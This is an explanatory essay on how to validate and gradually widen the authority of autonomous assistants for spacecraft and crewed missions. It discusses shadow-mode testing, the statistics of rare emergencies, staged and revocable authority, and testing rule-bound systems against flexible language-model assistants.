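Wall (2026) reports in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* that the company plans to run its software, Solo, in shadow mode on a probe called DeepSpace-2. AstroForge then wants to launch another mission, Autonomy-1, in early 2027 and complete it without any commands from the ground after the spacecraft separates from its rocket.

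AstroForge's 200-kilogram probe, DeepSpace-2, had not flown by mid-November 2026. The company's web page *DeepSpace-2* gave a launch date in the last quarter of 2026, but the probe is due to travel with IM-3, an Intuitive Machines mission to the Moon. NASA lists IM-3 for early 2027, and Intuitive Machines is aiming for March or April, according to Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026). If Autonomy-1 stays on schedule, AstroForge may have few or no shadow-mode results before it gives the software control.

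Shadow mode is good for measuring how often an assistant raises false alarms, because every ordinary day is a test. To show that false alarms occur on less than 0.5 per cent of days, engineers would need about 600 days without a false alarm. Shadow mode is much less useful for testing how the assistant handles emergencies. Three years on the station would provide about five urgent cases, and five correct answers would show only that the assistant is at least 55 per cent reliable.

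The comparison also becomes unreliable once the assistant and the people disagree. If the assistant would have closed a valve that the controllers left open, everything that happens next follows from the open valve, and engineers can only simulate the effects of closing it. Even if the controllers' choice worked, the assistant's might have worked too.

Flying the software can still expose problems. Advanced Space, a company that tested neural-network software for planning manoeuvres on the uncrewed CAPSTONE spacecraft, reports that its first experiment accidentally triggered a software failure mode. The onboard error handling dealt with it.

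### Widening authority by stages

An agency could give the assistant more authority as its record improves. The assistant might begin in shadow mode, then advise the crew, then carry out reversible actions with approval, and later carry out some of them alone. At each stage, engineers would set how many clean results the assistant needed before advancing to the next.

NASA has taken a similar approach with software that starts up and shuts down an experiment rack on the station. The software issued 59 commands and monitored 236 data items, work that usually involved three flight controllers. NASA first showed that people on the ground could use it to power up and configure the rack, and then that astronauts could run it themselves. By 2019, according to Frank, NASA was extending the project so that astronauts would also decide when to do the job. These stages gave the crew more authority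 while the software kept following a prepared procedure.

AI systems can now build up a track record quickly on uncrewed satellites. In a test announced in August 2026, Shield AI (2026) used its Hivemind software to operate a satellite, with an onboard simulator that let operators check decisions before the satellite carried them out. Military Periscope's *Shield AI and Sedaro Test Artificial Intelligence on NOVI Satellite* (2026) reports that Hivemind issued 189 commands in 24 hours to manage the satellite's imaging, health and pointing. If all 189 were correct and independent, they would show a reliability of about 98.4 per cent for commands of that kind, but they would provide very little evidence of reliability in repairing a life-support system.

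One objection to staged authority is that an assistant could switch cabin lights correctly 3,000 times and still misjudge its first ammonia leak. A separate count for each kind of fault would prevent the assistant from gaining authority over leaks because of its record with lights. But the most dangerous faults are too rare for an assistant to earn authority over them in flight, especially on a single trip to Mars.

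The assistant should also be able to lose authority. It could go back to only giving advice after a software update, a failed sensor or a serious mistake. This would be easy on the Moon, where controllers could take over some of the work, but a Mars crew might have to do without the assistant's help just when a failed sensor had made the ship harder to understand.

### Testing the rules as well

Rule-bound systems need the same testing. Engineers can confirm that the software follows a procedure by checking every step, but they still have to find out whether the procedure works in the emergencies a crew will meet. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a set of rules handles at least 99 per cent of those emergencies, they would need 299 independent cases without a failure. An emergency that matches no rule would count as a failure unless the default safe state lasted long enough.

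Testing every combination of rules is as hard as testing every combination of faults. NASA's software for running an uncrewed space habitat could detect and respond to 159 faults, according to Frank, and those form 12,561 pairs. NASA evaluated the software in eight scenarios, which covered normal operation as well as faults. This was a research demonstration, and an agency would test flight software much more thoroughly, but it could not test every combination either. Just 20 yes-or-no conditions in a set of rules can combine in more than a million ways.

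Fixed software does allow some shortcuts in testing. Engineers can choose as few as eight tests that together cover every pair of settings for those 20 conditions. These tests would expose a rule that fails whenever the pump is off and the backup power is on, but they could miss one that fails only when a hatch is also closed. Engineers can also prove that some rules never affect each other and then test them separately.

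Mistakes are also easier to correct in a rule than in a language model. Engineers can change one line of the rule, work out which situations the change affects, and repeat the tests for those situations. Retraining a language model to fix one mistake may change its answers to faults it used to handle correctly, so engineers have to repeat far more of the testing.

An agency could compare flexible and rule-bound assistants without first proving that either is 99 per cent reliable. Suppose crews with a flexible assistant solved 80 per cent of unfamiliar faults and crews with a rule-bound one solved 60 per cent. A trial with about 80 independent faults for each arrangement would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The trial would have to include human crews, because a rule-bound assistant leaves every unlisted fault to the astronauts, whose skill would affect the result.
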